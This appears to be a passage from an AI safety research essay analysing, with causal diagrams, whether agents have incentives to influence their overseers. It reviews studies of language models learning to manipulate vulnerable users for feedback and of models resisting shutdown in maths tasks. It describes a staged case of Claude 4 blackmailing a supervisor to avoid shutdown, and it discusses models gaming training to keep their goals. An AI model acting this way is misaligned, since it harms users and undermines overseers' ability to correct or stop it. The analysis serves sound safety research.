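Suppose designers want to stop the agent in the persuasion example from earning reward through its overseer's decision. They train a predictor on past records to estimate how likely the overseer is to let the agent continue, given the overseer's initial attitude and the agent's action. The agent's reward is 10 times this estimate, minus 1 if it persuades. In the graph, the action affects the overseer's decision, and the action and the initial attitude affect the reward. No arrow runs from the decision to the reward, so by the graphical test, the agent has no incentive to control the decision.

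But the overseers in the records let the agent continue 60% of the time when it left them alone and 90% of the time when it persuaded them, and the predictor has learned these rates. The agent therefore scores 6 for leaving the overseer alone and 8 for persuading, the same scores it would get if the overseer's real decision determined its reward.

If overseers became immune to persuasion, new records would show 60% with or without it. A predictor trained on those records would score persuasion at 5, and an agent trained on that reward would not try to persuade the overseer. The agent's policy therefore adapts, through the predictor, to how overseers react to it.

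| How designers obtain the predictor | Leave alone | Persuade |
|---|---|---|
| From records of overseers who respond to persuasion | 6 | 8 |
| From new records, after overseers become immune | 6 | 5 |
| By holding the overseer's original view fixed | 6 | 5 |

Kenton and colleagues found this flaw in the recommender design from *Agent Incentives*, which rewards the agent for the clicks that a model of the user predicts. They think its designers probably had the safer kind of predictor in mind, but the graph is the same for both kinds. They conclude that the graphical test is reliable only if no mechanism except a policy adapts to another mechanism. A predictor trained on people's reactions to the agent violates this condition, as does a reward model fitted to ratings from people whom earlier versions of the agent had influenced, so the condition is hard for language models to meet.

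Leaving out a component can have the same effect. In the actor-critic system, where one part chooses actions and another learns to score them, a diagram that treats only the critic as an agent shows no incentive to influence the world. Kenton and colleagues show that the incentive reappears if the analyst merges the two parts into a single decision. The choice of variables can also change the agent's apparent goal. If the diagram omits the reward, the procedure labels the reward's direct causes as utilities, so an agent that seeks approval only as a means to reward would appear to seek approval for its own sake.

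The procedure can also miss an agent. Suppose one agent's choice affects only a second agent's reward, and the second agent's choice affects the first agent's reward. The first agent could gain by adopting a policy that the second responds to favorably, but no arrow leads from its decision to its own reward, so the procedure treats that decision as an ordinary variable. An overseer who decides how closely to watch an agent based on its general behavior is much like the second agent.

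### Language models trained on approval

The clearest evidence that training can teach an AI system to influence people's judgements comes from Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained language models on feedback from simulated users, similar to thumbs-up ratings. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get better feedback. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving appropriately with the rest.

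A diagram of this experiment needs an arrow from the signs of a user's vulnerability to the model's decision. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable, and an ordinary reply earns 0.5 from everyone, while a manipulative one earns 1 from vulnerable users and 0 from the others. Without the arrow, the model has to treat everyone alike, so ordinary replies average 0.5, manipulative ones average 0.02, and the model appears to have no incentive to manipulate. With the arrow, it can manipulate only the vulnerable users and earn an average of 0.98 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.51. The average reward rises by only 0.01, so someone monitoring it would notice little.

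The experiment also comes close to cutting the path from manipulation to better feedback. The models did not manipulate users when doing so would not improve the feedback, as one would expect if feedback was the reason for the manipulation. The experiment compared kinds of user rather than two training runs, and the users were simulated. Even so, it is stronger evidence of directed influence than a count of manipulative replies would be. But it concerns people who rate answers, not overseers who can shut the system down.

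### Which goal explains the behaviour

The reward in a diagram is what training pays for, and a trained system may pursue something else. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how well a proposed goal predicts a system's choices. For each level of success at the goal, they take the most random policy that achieves it. They then find which of these policies, π, best predicts what the system does. For a single decision D with n possible actions, the score is

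max over π of E[log π(D | observations) − log(1/n)].

The second term is the accuracy of a blind guess. A mouse that can see where the cheese is and always goes to it scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. One that goes to the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that moves at random scores 0. The score is also 0 for any goal the decision cannot affect. So, by definition, cutting every path from an agent to its overseer's request removes any goal-directedness towards the request.

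The measure does not always identify the agent's goal. An agent that persuades its overseer four times in five scores 0.19 both for the goal of earning reward and for the goal of preventing a shutdown request. It also scores 0.19 for the goal of causing a request, because the measure does not distinguish pursuing a goal from pursuing its opposite. Testers therefore need cases in which the candidate goals lead to different actions. For example, if persuasion reduces the reward by 4 instead of 1, an agent that wants reward stays silent, while one that only wants to avoid a shutdown request still persuades.

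More observation of the same kind may not help. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and knows exactly how well each works. Some patients then start taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two causal models fit all the earlier records equally well. Under one, the first treatment succeeds for 20% of these patients and the second for 80%. Under the other, the rates are 80% and 40%. Someone who has only watched the AI can't tell which model it has learned, and so can't predict which treatment it will choose for these patients.

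Setting an overseer's request from outside is the same kind of change. An agent that has never interfered with its overseer in ordinary work might do so once the consequences of a request change, and we cannot rule this out from its record. Bellot and colleagues find that prediction tends to be easier if the value set from outside was already common in the records. If overseers sometimes stopped an agent for no reason, its response to a real request would probably be more predictable.

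In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a path-cutting test, though without an overseer. The language model GPT-OSS-20B had to reach a goal square in a small grid. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key in every run. When the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its wasted moves were towards the key. In another grid, where one of two equally short routes contained a useless key, it picked up the key in 67% of runs.

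Most, but not all, of the key-fetching in the first grid therefore depended on the path from the key through the door to the goal. A model that flattered its overseer in the same way would flatter much less once flattery no longer increased its reward, but it would not stop altogether, and redesigning the reward might not remove the rest. Arghal and colleagues also decoded the model's internal activity and found a rough map of the grid and short plans that mostly matched its moves. They argue that behavioural tests need to be supplemented with such evidence.

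### Self-preservation or unclear instructions

Tests of resistance to shutdown show how easily an analyst can put the wrong reward in a diagram. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* reviews an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 still went on to answer more problems in 88% to 95% of runs.

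The models had instructions to finish the problems and no reason to think that shutdown was more than an interruption. When the prompt included an instruction to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 67% with a clearer instruction and to 2% with one that put shutdown above every other instruction.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, then gave three leading models clearer instructions, telling them exactly what to do to let the shutdown happen, and resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they explained that the shutdown would delete the models so that a more capable system could replace them. A model protecting itself should have resisted more after hearing this.

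The clearer instructions change the reward in the diagram. Under the original prompt, a model that takes its task to be finishing the problems gets more reward by continuing. The clearer prompts make stopping part of the task, so continuing adds no reward. Most of the resistance disappeared when this gain was removed, as the diagram would predict for a system that tries to do what it understands its instructions to mean. Grok 4's 72% fits this prediction less well, unless Grok 4 read the first compliance prompt very differently from the other two models.

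These tests and the later ones by Biyani and colleagues mostly concern D2, the response to a shutdown that the models know is coming. In an experiment that Anthropic reported in 2025, Claude 4 tried to influence the overseer's decision itself. The model had access to fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. This shows that a language model can act along the path through H, but one staged scenario doesn't show how often models would do so in ordinary work.

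### Reasoning about training

Retraining is also a form of correction, and a model could try to influence it through how it behaves during training. Arghal and colleagues point out that a system with misaligned goals could behave well when that serves those goals. For example, a model might reason during training that giving the expected answer, instead of the one it believes right, will keep training from changing its goals.

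If the reward in the diagram is the score for the present episode, this reasoning should not change the answer. The action affects the training update, and the update affects later models' goals, but neither the update nor those goals affect the present score. The diagram therefore admits no incentive to control the update. A system that acts on such reasoning has a goal that extends beyond the episode, and a correct diagram would need a different utility node.

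The answer alone doesn't show why the model gave it, because a system that cared only about its score would also give the expected answer. A more informative test compares episodes the model believes will affect its training with episodes it believes will not. If both kinds are scored and the model answers the same way in both, its reasoning about training probably made no difference. If the scoring is the same in both and the model gives the answer it believes is right only when it expects no training to follow, it may be protecting its goals.

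### How well the system pursues its goal

A system that pursues the reward in the diagram may still pursue it badly. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate this from lack of ability. They estimate from small subtasks how well a model could do on a larger task if it used all its abilities, and then compute

(actual score − random score) / (best score its abilities allow − random score).

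Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random choices give 15 cm on average, the model's measuring skill would allow 18 cm, and it builds 17 cm. It scores 2/3 because it gains 2 cm over random choices, out of the 3 cm its skill would allow.

The researchers tested eight models in March and April 2025, and most scored below 1 on some tasks. Every model measured blocks less often when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the model and not just the task. These models are now several generations old, so the size of their shortfall is weak evidence about current systems.

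The test covers only the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues note that training may also have taught the models to keep replies short or finish quickly, which would discourage careful measurement. A model that seems to put little effort into the prompted goal may therefore be pursuing other goals as well.

If an agent falls short of optimal behavior, this weakens the diagram's evidence that the agent will influence its overseer more than its evidence that the agent has no incentive to. An agent that stops at the first adequate plan may never discover that persuading its overseer would increase its reward by 2. But if the graph is complete and contains no path through the request to the reward, no policy can gain reward that way. Even then, a clumsy agent may influence its overseer by accident.

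More capable systems should fit the diagram more closely, because competence requires some knowledge of causes. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that performs well under a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of it. For example, a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a new treatment must know how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect one another to make good decisions without retraining. The better the agent performs, the more accurate its model must be. However, the proof covers only decisions that do not affect the environment, such as predictions, so it does not apply to an agent that influences its overseer.

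Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result for agents whose actions do change the environment. Their method offers the agent pairs of goals and uses its choices to work out which outcome it is more likely to achieve. Repeating this with many pairs recovers the probability P of each change that an action can cause, with an error of at most

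√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Here n is the largest number of steps in the goals the agent can handle, and δ is the largest fraction by which its success rate may fall below the best possible. If n is 101 and δ is 0.1, one could work out the chance of a shutdown request from the agent's policy to within about 0.07 when the true chance is 0.4, and to within about 0.05 when it is 0.1. If the theorem's conditions held for the overseer in the persuasion example, such an agent would have to have learned that persuasion works.

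The bound is much weaker for rare events. If a request comes one time in a thousand, the error can be nearly five times the probability itself, so the agent need not have learned that requests happen at all. The proof also assumes that the agent observes its environment completely and that the environment's probabilities never change, but overseers have private thoughts and learn from experience.

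An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes is an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal policy of this kind gives no information about the environment's probabilities, so the agent need not have a model of the environment. This fits the case for short-horizon training, since an agent that gets no credit for later effects need not learn how its overseer will react later. But a language model will already have learned a lot about people from text, and short-horizon training would not remove that knowledge.

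### What the general argument for shutdown avoidance needs

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues that the usual case for expecting capable agents to avoid shutdown is incomplete. The usual case is that survival helps an agent achieve almost any goal, so agents with almost any goal will probably try to survive and will therefore avoid shutdown. But an agent may have several goals, and avoiding shutdown can help with one while hindering another, such as respecting people's wishes. The case therefore also needs a premise about which goals the agent has and how it weighs them.

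The argument needs an even stronger premise to show that people could not stop an agent whose actions were leading to an existential catastrophe. Such a catastrophe would make most goals impossible to achieve, including many that have nothing to do with human welfare. According to the paper, experiments do not establish this premise either. Schlatter's study used a single task that threatened no harm, and one of the thirteen models accounted for most of the persistent resistance.

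The paper makes a similar objection to a theorem of Thornley's, which says that under certain conditions an agent that expects to do better by continuing will prevent its shutdown button from being pressed. The theorem describes an agent that nobody has yet asked to stop. A request to stop could change the agent's mind, because it is evidence that something is wrong and because an agent that cares about people's wishes may not want to defy it. The paper compares such an agent to a dog that wants to eat what it has found in the street but drops it when told to.

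A diagram cannot supply the missing premises, but it can show what they have to be. Suppose that in the persuasion example, continuing after an overseer has wanted a shutdown brings a 5% chance of disaster, and that otherwise there is no danger. Let C be the amount that a disaster subtracts from the agent's reward. If the agent leaves the overseer alone and obeys, it expects 6, as before. If it persuades, three overseers in ten let it continue against their better judgement, and it expects

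0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × (10 − 0.05C) − 1 = 8 − 0.015C.

The agent gains from persuasion only if C is below about 133, roughly 13 times its reward for finishing the task. If the diagram has no arrow from the disaster to the reward, C is 0 and the agent persuades. The threshold also depends on the agent's beliefs. If the agent thought that overseers were usually wrong to worry, and put the chance of disaster at 0.5%, the threshold would rise to about 1,333.

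The diagram also shows how the paper's two replies to Thornley differ. An agent that cares about the disaster has a reason both to obey a request and to leave the overseer free to make one. An agent that cares only about not defying requests has no reason at D1 to leave the overseer free. It can avoid having to obey by making sure that nobody asks, and in the persuasion example it gains 2 by doing so.

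The remaining question is which reward function an agent learns in training. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar studied an agent that has learned a reward function consistent with its training and then meets a situation that training never covered. They assume that it is equally likely to have learned any function that fits. For every function that favours shutting down, they construct another by swapping the reward for being shut down with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to. If the agent gives enough weight to future rewards, the new function favours staying on. When there are many such states, only a small minority of the functions favour shutdown.

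*Revisiting the shutdown problem* rejects the assumption of equal likelihood. A person who has learned not to steal garden snakes will not steal an albino snake, even if they have never seen one, and AI systems also carry what they have learned into new situations. This seems right, since nobody thinks training leaves behaviour in new situations entirely open, but systems can carry over the wrong lesson, as the language model did when it fetched a key that opened nothing. An agent that learned during training that reassuring its overseer leads to good results might keep reassuring them when they ought to be alarmed.
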